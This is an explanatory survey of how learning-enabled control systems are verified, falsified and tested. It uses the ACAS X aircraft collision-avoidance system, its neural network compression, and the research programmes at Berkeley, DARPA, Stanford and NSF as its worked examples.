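# Verifying, Falsifying and Testing Learning-Enabled Control Systems: Research Programmes and Their Methods

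## Learning-enabled control, explained through drone collision avoidance

A learning-enabled control system controls a physical machine, such as an aircraft, a car or a robot arm, using at least one component whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by engineers. This learning-enabled component is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure tunes the parameters until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Networks are useful where rules are hard to write, as in reading a camera image, and sometimes where good rules exist but take up too much memory. However, they make it hard to show that the machine is safe, because a reviewer cannot follow a trained network's parameters line by line like source code, and a test covers only the cases that the engineers ran.

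Several research programmes try to supply the missing evidence, and a surprising number of them started on the same small problem of keeping one aircraft, often unmanned, from flying into another. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) lists collision avoidance among the first applications of neural network verification (mathematical proofs about networks) and of adaptive stress testing (automated search for the most likely failures). The problem is convenient because a few numbers describe the situation, the system makes one decision a second from a short list, and there is an agreed definition of failure.

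### The control loop

Sensors on the vehicle measure where it is and what is around it. The network turns the measurements into a command, the vehicle carries the command out, the surroundings do whatever they do (another pilot turns, the wind shifts), and the sensors measure again. Controller, vehicle, sensors and surroundings together make up the closed loop, in which each action changes the next observation. With $x_t$ for the state of the vehicle and its surroundings at step $t$,

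$$o_t = h(x_t, v_t), \qquad u_t = \pi(o_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t).$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation, $\pi$ the controller and $u_t$ its command. The terms $v_t$ and $w_t$ are disturbances, meaning anything random or uncontrolled that acts on the system, such as sensor noise or another pilot's manoeuvre.

A network that sorts photographs has no such loop, because a wrong label does not change the next photograph. In a controller, a wrong command affects the next state, $x_{t+1}$, and everything later starts from there. For example, an aircraft that flies at 300 ft/s and turns at 1.5 degrees per second moves roughly 1,540 ft sideways in 20 seconds. If it starts the turn seven seconds late, it has moved only about 660 ft by the same moment. The 880 ft difference matters because failure is usually defined as a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft are within 500 ft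 horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other at the same moment.

Seven seconds is also a realistic figure. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) simulated one encounter twice, first with the original avoidance logic and then with a neural network trained to imitate it. The network issued its first advisory (the manoeuvre that a collision avoidance system recommends or commands) seven seconds before the original did, and avoided a near mid-air collision (NMAC) that occurred under the original. The discrepancy happened to help in this encounter, but there is no guarantee that it would in others.

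Errors can also persist in the controller itself. Many controllers take their own last command as an input to avoid changing direction every second, so a wrong command affects the next decision even if the vehicle has hardly moved. But feedback also corrects many errors, and a one-second lapse often does no harm because the next command makes up for it. The share of wrong answers on a fixed list of states, which is what a classifier's accuracy measures, therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often the closed loop will fail.

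### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

Large airliners already carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which applies a large set of if-then rules to straight-line projections of two aircraft's flight paths. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, credit it with preventing many collisions but point out that the rules assume the pilot will obey. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. Reversing the TCAS advice would have prevented the collision, but the system's logic did not allow it. The successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), drops most of the rules. Its core is a table of numbers that a computer optimises against a probability model of how aircraft and pilots behave.

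ACAS X comes in several versions. ACAS Xa is for airliners and gives only vertical advisories. MGHPCC's *ACAS X* lists the others as ACAS Xu for large unmanned aircraft, ACAS sXu for small ones, and ACAS Xr for helicopters and urban air mobility. The drone versions also command turns, to make up for the lower climb and descent rates they can command. According to R&D World's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, sXu has to keep small drones clear of other aircraft and one another, amid obstacles and terrain. The part of Xu that handles turns matters most here.

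ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of decisions under uncertainty. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. For the horizontal logic, the state consists of seven variables: the distance $\rho$ to the other aircraft, called the intruder; the direction $\theta$ in which the intruder lies; the intruder's heading $\psi$, relative to that of the aircraft carrying the system; the speeds $v_{own}$ of that aircraft and $v_{int}$ of the intruder; the time $\tau$ until the aircraft lose their vertical separation; and the previous advisory $a_{prev}$. The five possible advisories are clear of conflict, weak left and weak right (turns at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (turns at 3 degrees per second).

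Because a turn does not change the vertical geometry, the designers combine all the vertical variables into a single countdown, $\tau$. The vertical logic instead keeps the relative altitude and the two climb rates as separate variables and combines all the horizontal ones into a single time. Each extra variable multiplies the size of the table, so the computation is possible only because of this saving.

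The model represents unpredictable behaviour with random transitions. As Katz and colleagues describe it, the intruder applies random accelerations drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and the pilot takes a random time to respond. The designers express their goals through penalties, with a large one for an NMAC and a small one for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Without the small penalties, the system would alert all the time and pilots would stop trusting it.

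Dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from the end, fills in the table. The score of advisory $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward (a cost with a minus sign), $P$ gives the chances of each next state $s'$, and the maximum stands for acting as well as possible from then on. The right-hand side needs the scores one step later. Since $\tau$ counts down to zero, the computation can begin at $\tau=0$, where it is plain who has collided, and go back one step at a time.

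A toy version with invented numbers, in the vertical dimension because it is easier to picture, shows what comes out. Altitude relative to the intruder comes in boxes, and being in the intruder's box at time zero costs 100. Each second of alerting costs 1. Without an alert the aircraft stays in its box with probability 0.8 and drifts one box up or down with probability 0.1 each. A climb advisory moves it up one box with probability 0.8, two boxes with probability 0.1, and not at all with probability 0.1 (descending is the mirror image). For an aircraft exactly level with the intruder, the expected costs are these:

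| Steps before the crossing | No alert | Climb | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.00 | 11.00 | climb |
| 2 | 9.00 | 2.90 | climb |
| 3 | 2.54 | 2.18 | climb |
| 4 | 1.98 | 2.18 | wait |

The 2.90 in the second row is 1 for the alert, plus 0.8 times the cost of the box above one step later (1), plus 0.1 times the cost of staying level (11), plus 0.1 times the cost of the box two up (0). Four steps out, waiting has a lower expected cost than alerting because the aircraft will probably still have time to climb later and may drift out of danger on its own. This preference for waiting comes from the calculation, since nobody wrote a rule for it. Kochenderfer and colleagues found a similar pattern in plots of a simplified ACAS X. When the intruder is some way off at nearly the same altitude, the best action is to delay the alert until it is clearer which aircraft will end up above the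 other. The plots surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because its rules contain no such delay.

The 2012 vertical table took about 10 minutes to compute on a single thread of a desktop computer and occupied about 300 MB. The model has more possible paths than there are particles in the universe, but the table covers all of them because the backward step does not need to list them.

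In flight, the system uses the finished table once a second. Sensors are imperfect, so the tracking software does not report one state. It reports a set of possible states $s^{(i)}$ with weights $b(s^{(i)})$ that express how probable each one is. The system looks up the scores for all of them and picks the advisory with the best weighted average:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i b(s^{(i)})\, Q(s^{(i)}, a).$$

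Before the system chooses an advisory, designers can apply "online costs", adjustments that are not stored in the table. One discourages descents close to the ground. Another rules out a manoeuvre that would clash with what the other aircraft's system has announced. When there are several intruders, ACAS X gives each advisory its worst score across all of them and selects the advisory with the highest result.

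ACAS X, which MGHPCC describes as using machine learning, does so only in a loose sense. Recorded flights shape its probability models, but its table is computed by solving a stated optimisation problem. The learned component, in the sense used here, came later, when researchers trained neural networks to imitate the table.

### Measuring safety in simulated encounters

Real NMACs are too rare for designers to judge such a table by counting them, so they test it on artificial encounters sampled from an encounter model. This is a probability model, fitted to recorded flights, of how aircraft move when they come close to one another. The models behind ACAS X drew on nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. Researchers picked the encounters out of the tracks and fitted two Bayesian networks to them, which are graphs that record which quantities depend on which,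 and how strongly. The first network supplies a starting situation, and the second supplies the changes from one time step to the next. Aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster, so a model that drew altitude and speed separately would generate unrealistic traffic. Katz and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of encounter model. Correlated models are for aircraft in contact with air traffic control, whose movements a controller may have coordinated, and uncorrelated models are for aircraft flying by sight.

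An encounter simulator replays each sampled encounter with and without the avoidance system and counts NMACs. The standard summary is the risk ratio,

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{NMAC with the system})}{P(\text{NMAC without it})},$$

so that 1 means no benefit and 0 means perfect protection. An NMAC is not yet a crash; Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten would be an actual collision. The convenience of counting NMACs is that the simulator can treat aircraft as points and ignore their shapes.

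In the 2012 simulations, a prototype of ACAS X had a risk ratio of 0.048, against 0.090 for TCAS, and issued 40% fewer alerts overall. But when two aircraft approached closely spaced parallel runways, it issued 38% more advisories than TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that its table was optimised using a model that did not include parallel approaches.

### From one table to 45 networks

The horizontal table for ACAS Xu divides seven variables into discrete steps, giving 120 million states. It stores a number for each of five advisories in every state, so it holds 600 million numbers and takes up over 2 GB. Dynamic programming produces a table of hundreds of gigabytes, which the designers had already thinned out by a factor of 180. Because certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, Julian and colleagues wanted something small enough for older certified hardware, ideally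 below 120 MB.

Conventional compression either left the table too large or changed too many of its advisories. In 2016 Julian, Lopez and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, tried folding the table along its symmetries. The most faithful folded table changed the best advisory in only 0.34% of states but took up 813 MB, while the smallest took up 173 MB and changed it in 11.6%. Decision trees, which Julian and colleagues tried in the 2018 paper, got more than 6% of states wrong at sizes up to 100 MB. A neural network with six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters did much better. It took the seven state variables as inputs and produced a score for each of the five advisories. It needed 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the table's size, and its best advisory differed from the table's in about 2% of states.

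The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, needed some thought. An ordinary squared error makes the scores accurate on average. But the first and second best advisories often have nearly equal scores, and a tiny error is then enough to swap them. With the plain squared error the network reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. The researchers therefore made the loss lopsided. If $e_a$ is the network's score for advisory $a$ minus the table's, the loss in a given state has the form

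$$L = \sum_a k_a\, e_a^2, \qquad k_a = \begin{cases} 4c & \text{if } a \text{ is the best advisory and } e_a < 0,\\ c & \text{if } a \text{ is another advisory and } e_a > 0,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with a constant $c$ larger than 1. An error that pushes the best advisory down or another one up is expensive, and an error that widens the gap between them is cheap. The factor of four balances the fact that there are four other advisories for every best one. With this loss the agreement on turn advisories rose to 90–94%.

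In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had a lower probability of an NMAC than the table it was trained to imitate, $1.272\times10^{-4}$ against $1.546\times10^{-4}$. But it was about 50 times slower in the 2018 comparison, a serious problem when there may be up to 30 intruders and an advisory is due every second. So in 2018 Julian and colleagues replaced the single network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of $\tau$ and $a_{prev}$. Each takes the five remaining inputs and has six hidden layers of 45 units, with about 11,000 parameters. Only one network has to run for any given state, and the set ran slightly faster than the table.

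What happened next is a good lesson in why people simulate the closed loop. On plots of which advisory comes out where, the small networks looked like a close match. In 10 million simulated encounters, against a slightly updated table, they did noticeably worse, and two rounds of repairs followed:

| Version | P(NMAC) | P(alert) | P(reversal) | P(split advisory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6705 | 0.0270 | 0.0969 |
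| 45 networks, first attempt | 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5668 | 0.0475 | 0.0701 |
| With the "clear of conflict" penalty taken out | 1.564 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6098 | 0.0435 | 0.0754 |
| Also trained with online costs | 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6513 | 0.0314 | 0.0801 |

A reversal is a change from left to right or back, and a split advisory is a turn command interrupted by a premature "clear of conflict". The first repair dealt with a sudden jump in the data. The table subtracts a penalty from "clear of conflict" when an alert is under way and the aircraft are still due to pass within 4,000 ft of each other, and the penalty stops abruptly at the edge of that region. The network computes a continuous function and handles such jumps badly, so the researchers removed the penalty before training and added it back afterwards with a formula. The second repair dealt with the lopsided loss, which had widened the gap between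 the best advisory and the rest so much that the designers' online costs were too weak to change the outcome. Julian and colleagues fixed this by applying those costs before deciding which advisory should count as best during training.

The figures don't really show that the final networks are safer than the table. If every encounter counts equally, 10 million encounters gave about 1,451 NMACs with the networks and 1,472 with the table, and counts of this size would vary by nearly 40 between independent samples. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that suggests, because both versions flew the same encounters. A fair reading is that the networks are as safe as the table in these encounters, which is also the 2018 conclusion. The first attempt was clearly worse, with some 370 more NMACs than the table.

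Julian and colleagues attribute the larger gain of 2016 to smoothness. Where the true state falls between two grid points, the network computes a score for exactly that state, while their baseline table used the nearest grid point. A better lookup method, such as the interpolation between neighbouring points that Katz and colleagues describe in ACAS X, might have closed part of the gap without any network. The 2016 encounters also concentrated on near misses, and Julian and colleagues leave open whether the drop in alerts would also occur in ordinary traffic.

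The standardised systems use tables rather than networks, which are research artefacts, and no source up to 2026 shows otherwise. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Detect and Avoid Goes Autonomous* dates the published standard for ACAS Xu to late 2020, and Katz and colleagues, who include engineers from the laboratory that developed ACAS X, mention networks only as something that research has explored. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) works with open-source networks called HCAS and VCAS, for horizontal and vertical avoidance, and describes them as proofs of concept inspired by early prototypes. Researchers are still looking for other ways to shrink the table. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), for example, uses a compact kind of decision graph. ACAS X itself is in flight tests on new aircraft. AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid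 Flight Testing* reports scripted encounters around a Californian airport with an uncrewed-aircraft system built on ACAS X.

So a proof or counterexample about the ACAS Xu networks is not a finding about any system in service. The networks are well known because they make a useful test case. They are small, perform a task a layman can understand, and can be compared with a table. *Reluplex* (2017), an early tool for proving properties of networks, used them as its case study, and many papers followed.

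### System, environment, requirement

Any claim that a control system is safe has three inputs: a model $S$ of the system, a model $E$ of the environment, and a requirement $\Phi$, a mathematically stated property that the system must satisfy. The claim is that $S$, placed in $E$, satisfies $\Phi$, or in symbols

$$S \parallel E \models \Phi.$$

For the compressed ACAS Xu, $S$ would contain the 45 networks, the rule that selects among them, the rule that picks the highest score, and equations for how the aircraft turns. $E$ would specify how the intruder may move and how large the sensor errors may be. The obvious $\Phi$ is that no NMAC ever occurs, meaning there is no time $t$ when the horizontal distance is below 500 ft and the vertical distance is below 100 ft.

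Julian and colleagues suggest proving an easier $\Phi$, namely that the network always alerts when an intruder is close. This property concerns only the network's inputs and outputs, so $S$ no longer includes the vehicle, and $E$ is reduced to a range of input values. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, observe that most work on these networks has been open-loop in this way, although the system's purpose is to avoid collisions, which depends on the closed loop between network and vehicle. A network could pass many sensible input-output checks and still steer the vehicle into an intruder over 30 seconds of consecutive decisions.

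The weakest part of a claim is most often $E$. The parallel runways were one example, and pilot behaviour is another. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer note in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that earlier logic assumed pilots respond to every alert in the same way, and that safety can degrade when they don't. Engineers try to limit the problem by declaring an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work and for which they offer evidence. Within that domain, $E$ should allow everything that can really happen. If it allows much more, no system passes, because an intruder that is free to do anything can chase its target.

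Verification means proving that $\Phi$ holds for every case that $S$ and $E$ allow. Falsification means searching for one case in which $\Phi$ fails. Such a case, written out as a concrete input or trajectory, is called a counterexample. Testing is the older and broader activity of running the system in chosen or randomly drawn cases and checking what happens. The three overlap in practice, since a falsification tool runs many tests and uses earlier results to choose the next one, but their results establish quite different things.

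A proof can cover infinitely many cases. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) argue for proof in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* because simulations can test only finitely many encounters, and a network's outputs between the tested points are hard to predict. But the guarantee depends on the models used in the proof. If the sensors are noisier than $E$ allows, the proof is still mathematically correct but no longer applies to the aircraft.

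A counterexample is easier to justify, because one trajectory is enough to refute the claim that $\Phi$ always holds in the model, and anyone can replay it. It doesn't show how often such a failure would occur, and if the simulator is wrong, the failure may not occur in reality at all. A favourable $E$ makes a counterexample stronger. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that only flies straight. A failure under these assumptions is hard to dismiss, whereas a proof of safety under them would have left many questions unanswered. A search that finds no counterexample is weak evidence of safety, because the search may have been poor.

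Regulators and designers often need a failure rate, such as the probability of an NMAC per encounter. A failure rate allows for the occasional failure that a proof would have to exclude, and it lets people compare systems, as the risk ratio does. But estimating it requires $E$ to be a full probability distribution, with the right frequency for every kind of encounter, not just a list of possible encounters. Safer systems also need more simulation. If the true probability is one in a billion, plain random simulation needs billions of encounters to produce a useful estimate, as Katz and colleagues point out.

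A run-time alarm is different because it comes while the machine is operating. A monitor checks whether the present measurements still fit the assumptions in $E$, or whether the present course is about to violate $\Phi$. The result applies only to that moment and that check. The alarm's value depends on whether there is a safe fallback and enough time to use it. The ACAS X plots of 2012 show an example. They come from a simplified model in which the pilot takes exactly five seconds to react, so when a potential collision is less than five seconds away, it is optimal to issue no advisory.

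## The research programmes and what they set out to do

Four American programmes have tried to organise this research. Verified AI is an agenda written at the University of California, Berkeley. The Stanford Center for AI Safety is a standing group of professors funded by companies and public agencies. Under Assured Autonomy, DARPA, the US military's research agency, hired teams to build and demonstrate safety technology. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is a grant scheme of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which mostly funds university research.

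The people in these programmes overlap a good deal. Dorsa Sadigh, a roboticist, helped write Verified AI and later became one of the Stanford centre's first four professors. Both universities also worked for DARPA on Assured Autonomy. Agreement between the programmes is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

### Berkeley's five challenges

Formal methods is the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software. Its tools need the three inputs $S$, $E$ and $\Phi$ (system, environment and requirement), and in traditional applications these are fairly easy to come by, since the system is a circuit or a program and its surroundings reach it through a well-defined interface. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, asked what goes wrong when part of the system has learned its behaviour. They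 had published a first version in July 2016. Their answer is five challenges, with a principle for each:

| Challenge | Why learning makes it hard | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Nobody can list every variable in rush-hour traffic | Identify the assumptions that safety depends on, monitor them, and gather data to improve the model |
| Writing the specification | There is no mathematical definition of a pedestrian | Specify the behaviour of the whole system, and develop numerical specifications for its learned parts |
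| Modelling a system that learns | A network has thousands of parameters and may change in use | Build simpler abstractions of it, and have it explain its outputs |
| Computing the answer | Most tools answer only yes or no, and they scale badly | Develop randomised and numerical versions of formal methods |
| Designing systems that are correct from the start | No theory covers combinations of learned and ordinary components | Build components from examples and specifications together, and combine design-time with run-time checks |

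The usual remedy for an unknown environment, allowing more in $E$ than can really occur, produces so many spurious failures in traffic that the results are useless. Seshia and colleagues propose working in the other direction, by looking for an assumption $A$ that is enough to guarantee safety:

$$E \models A \;\Rightarrow\; S \parallel E \models \Phi.$$

The system then checks $A$ while it runs. For a collision avoidance system, $A$ might be that the intruder turns no faster than 3 degrees per second. Ideally $A$ would be as weak as possible, so that the guarantee covers the most situations. But the weakest assumption could depend on what the other pilot intends to do, which no sensor measures. The designers would then have to use a stricter assumption that the sensors can check, and the guarantee would sometimes lapse when the aircraft is in no danger. By 2017, Seshia and colleagues had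 extracted such assumptions only in simple cases.

They avoid having to define a pedestrian by stating the requirement for the whole car instead of the network. For example, "the car keeps a minimum distance from every object" is easy to write down. They suspect that the learned component often doesn't need an exact specification, and that a rough one, inferred from its behaviour, is enough for testing it.

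A model learned from data also contains uncertain numbers, and the result has to account for that uncertainty. Seshia and colleagues recommend, among other techniques, the convex Markov decision process, in which a transition probability can lie anywhere within a stated range. In the toy problem with boxes of altitude, not alerting one step before the crossing had an expected cost of 80, based on a 0.8 probability of staying level with the intruder. If the recorded flights only place that probability between 0.7 and 0.9, a cautious verifier has to use the worst value, 0.9, which raises the expected cost to 90.

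The fourth challenge reflects a theoretical limit. A hybrid system mixes continuous motion with sudden switches, such as an aircraft that changes its turn rate whenever an advisory changes. Even for linear hybrid systems, whether the system can reach a given state is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question in every case. Researchers must therefore restrict themselves to easier classes of system or accept methods that sometimes give no answer or a wrong one. Seshia and colleagues favour turning verification into optimisation, where a program searches for the behaviour that comes closest to violating the requirement.

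They suggest generating test data with control improvisation, which produces random examples under three constraints. For aircraft encounters, a hard constraint would rule out flight paths that no aircraft can fly, a soft constraint would keep most encounters similar to recorded ones, and a randomness requirement would prevent the generator from repeating the same few encounters.

Seshia and colleagues think correct-by-construction design is probably the toughest of the five challenges. The most common approach pairs a learner with an oracle that answers its queries. The learner proposes a component, the oracle looks for a counterexample, and the learner adds it to its examples. This repeats until the oracle finds no more counterexamples. The final component comes with a proof only if the oracle is a complete verifier and not just a good search program. The researchers concede that correctness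 by construction will be difficult "if not impossible" for many systems, including self-driving cars. For those systems, they would add run-time checks and a simpler, verified backup. The five challenges have stayed the same since, although by 2022 the three researchers had increased the number of principles from five to fifteen.

### Continual assurance at DARPA

Collins Aerospace, a DARPA contractor, notes that civil aviation rules expect engineers to specify a component's correct behaviour completely and verify it before the aircraft flies. Current approval methods also assume that a system stops learning once it is in service. DARPA announced Assured Autonomy in 2017 to replace this one-time approval with continual assurance. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* defines continual assurance as an assurance of safety and correct function that engineers give provisionally at design time, then monitor,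 update and evaluate in operation as the system and its environment change.

The assurance is provisional because it depends on conditions that may stop holding. Collins Aerospace, which worked with Stanford, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, made those conditions explicit with contracts, which state what each component assumes and what it guarantees in return. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera network estimates how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a taxiway, and that its contract guarantees an error below 1 m whenever the image is clear. The steering controller's contract guarantees that the aircraft stays within 3 m of the centreline whenever the error is below 1 m. Together the two contracts imply that the aircraft stays within 3 m as long as the image is clear. Neither contract guarantees a clear image, so a run-time monitor has to check for one.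 If the camera is obscured, the guarantee lapses and the aircraft needs a fallback, such as stopping.

The Collins team planned to put such reasoning into an assurance case that a computer could check. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In Galois' plan, *Assured Learning*, the software reassesses the level of assurance when an assumption made during design fails, then either informs the user or changes its own behaviour.

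DARPA tried out the first phase's results on three kinds of vehicle:

| Vehicle | Developers | Evaluators | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test aircraft, on the ground | UC Berkeley, Collins Aerospace, SGT Inc. | Boeing | Follow the centreline while taxiing and avoid obstacles |
| Polaris MRZR military vehicle | HRL Laboratories | US Army Ground Vehicle Systems Center | Follow a planned path and steer around obstacles |
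| Undersea vehicle | Vanderbilt University, University of Pennsylvania | Northrop Grumman | Inspect structures on the seafloor without a map |

Galois led another team with Purdue, Oregon State, Rice and the University of Texas at Austin. The research institute SRI also took part, and SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)* puts its share of the funding at $2.02 million. DARPA's programme page gives no total funding figure.

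DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the outcome of the 18-month first phase. In the taxiing exercise, the monitors detected an obstacle and triggered a manoeuvre around it. When the camera image was noisy or obscured, they stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. TaxiNet, a network for the same taxiing task, later became a common test case. For design-time analysis, the Berkeley team contributed VerifAI, a toolkit that grew out of the Verified AI agenda. HRL's researchers first computed situations in which they expected the learned component to misbehave, then confirmed in simulation that it did before testing on the vehicle. Under water, the learned component needed only basic guidance and did in one mission what would typically take several.

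It is hard to say how much this improved safety. DARPA did not report how many runs, missed obstacles or false alarms there were, so the exercises show that the monitors can work but not how reliably. In the Collins demonstration, the monitor caught a simulated defect, and real defects may differ from the ones testers think of. As DARPA describes them, the exercises also tested changes in the environment much more than changes in the system. None included a network that kept learning in use, although such systems were a large part of the reason for wanting continual assurance.

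Sandeep Neema, who managed the programme, said that important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology. He wanted the second phase to scale it up, cover more hazards and make it more robust to changes in the environment. DARPA had promised that the programme would produce publicly available tools, and its page links to a portal for them. The page gives no final measurement of how much safer any of the vehicles became.

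### Stanford's widening subject

The Stanford centre has the closest ties to drone collision avoidance. Its co-directors include Mykel Kochenderfer, who worked on ACAS X and on compressing it into neural networks, and its faculty includes David Dill, who helped develop Reluplex. *Affiliates Program*, an undated early brochure from the Stanford Center for AI Safety, lists both, along with Sadigh and Clark Barrett, a specialist in automated reasoning, and divides their work into three topics. Formal techniques covered specifications, verification, robustness to adversarial inputs and automatic test generation. Learning and control covered safe exploration and safe planning. Transparency covered fairness, explanations, and the diagnosis and repair of faulty systems. Apart from fairness, most of this would also fit Berkeley's agenda.

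By Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026) there were more than 16 affiliated faculty in seven departments, psychiatry among them, and five research areas:

- autonomous and safety-critical systems
- verification, validation and assurance
- foundation model safety, which concerns large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots
- human-AI collaboration and oversight
- trustworthy AI, governance and policy.

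Two of the five headings now cover the original concern with controllers and proofs. The schedule for the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *SAFE Annual Meeting 2026*, on 5 October 2026, shows the same mixture. It lists a talk by the head of safeguards at the AI company Anthropic and a student's talk on adaptive stress testing for language models. Robert Moss, who helped develop ACAS X, and Sydney Katz were to speak about monitoring safety performance. They run a company that builds risk models for insuring autonomous machines.

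Companies pay between $50,000 and $300,000 a year to belong to the centre, and those on the highest tier help to define flagship projects. The results are open to everyone. Sponsors also include DARPA, NSF, Ford and Open Philanthropy. Because the professors choose their own topics and methods, the centre has no single deliverable or standard of evidence for outsiders to judge it by.

### What NSF accepted as evidence

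NSF, by contrast, wrote its standard of evidence into the rules of its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. It set up the programme with two philanthropic partners, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant, a quarter of the $20 million that NSF planned to spend over two years.

NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, had six requirements. Each proposal had to explain why the system should contain a learned component, define safety for the whole system in plain English, justify why that safety property is critical, and name the conditions under which it holds. It also had to offer a technique for establishing how far the system has the property, and validate that technique through rigorous simulation, prototyping and work with actual systems. NSF would return without review any proposal for the larger grants, of up to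 $1.5 million, that did not plan an experiment on an actual system. It excluded work that makes a system safer only by making it more accurate, as well as work on defence against attackers.

NSF warned that verifying a learned component for all possible inputs might be impossible, and it accepted either mathematical proof or analysis supported by experiments. The guarantees could rest on systematically generated data from environments that are realistic "yet appropriately pessimistic". This is a sensible compromise, but much depends on what counts as "appropriately" pessimistic. A failure rate measured against unusually aggressive intruders should overstate the rate in ordinary traffic, so it is a cautious estimate. But this caution covers only the dangers that someone thought to exaggerate, and would not make up for an omission like the parallel runways in ACAS X.

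The first round, which NSF (2023) announced on 31 October, gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. According to NSF's summaries, two concern generative AI, and the rest deal with robots, vehicles, power systems or general learning methods. A University of Virginia project called CRASH looks for rare but realistic scenarios in which self-driving software fails, then improves the software so that the failure doesn't happen again. The universities of Illinois and South Carolina received money for "guaranteed tubes". A guaranteed tube is a corridor around a vehicle's planned path that the vehicle provably never leaves, even while adapting to something unexpected.

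Adams (2024), in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, reports that Illinois received $800,000 in the second round to monitor and certify foundation models. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* reports $400,000 for a framework that combines control theory with formal methods. If NSF kept to its planned $20 million, the second round came to about $9 million. NSF has archived its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* funding page, so there is no open call, though four-year grants from 2024 can run until 2028.

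In February 2025 the grant holders met at the University of Pennsylvania. The organisers also invited researchers in machine learning theory and language models to broaden the discussion. The resulting report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), covers four working groups, on defining safety, designing for it, analysing it, and attacks and defences. NSF had excluded attacks and defences from its call two years earlier.

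The group on definitions found that people use "safe" in three senses: the system stays out of bad states (the drone never hits the ceiling), it withstands an adversary, or the people around it can understand what it will do and where its limits are. A network that gives correct answers for the wrong reasons is unsafe in the third sense even if it passes every test. Most of the grant holders came from control theory and formal methods, whose tools are best suited to the first sense.

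The participants recommended building safety into learning algorithms from the start, making verification part of AI agents' workflow, and using language models to help draft requirements and proofs. They also argued for public funding of such research because companies find it hard to make money from safety. That may well be true, but many of the participants depend on public research grants and so have an interest in the argument.

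### Proof or statistics

Verified AI, Assured Autonomy and the NSF scheme all address the safety of the whole system and combine analysis at design time with monitoring in operation. They also call for the assumptions about the environment to be written down.

The programmes disagree about whether the learned component needs an exact specification. Seshia and colleagues doubt that it does, whereas Collins Aerospace's contracts require a formal specification for every component, including the network. Contracts let engineers replace one component and recheck only that one. But for a camera network, someone must then define a "clear" image precisely enough for a monitor to recognise it, which is another form of the pedestrian problem.

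The larger disagreement is about what kind of evidence to aim for. Verified AI's ideal is proof. DARPA likewise complained that machine learning lacks the mathematics to guarantee correctness, and it funded methods that would supply some. NSF would accept either proof or well-founded experiment, and a company that insures machines needs a probability of failure. The gap is narrower in practice because Seshia and colleagues use "formal verification" broadly enough to include simulations that search for violations of a formal requirement, so a system verified in this sense may have no proof behind it.

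According to *Science of Safe AI*, worst-case guarantees are hard to obtain for large systems. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible, but they can miss rare events, and the input distribution they are based on may change after deployment.

Probabilistic guarantees are also difficult to combine. Suppose a controller makes 30 decisions in an encounter and each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one wrong decision is 0.1% if the errors always occur together and 3% if they never coincide. Nobody can narrow that range without knowing how the errors depend on one another, and the calculation doesn't account for which errors lead to a collision. A worst-case guarantee avoids the problem of combining probabilities, because if each decision is guaranteed to be right, all 30 are.

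Some workshop participants also worried that if designers exaggerate the worst case, the system could become so cautious that it is less safe. The small penalties for alerting in ACAS X guard against a similar problem.

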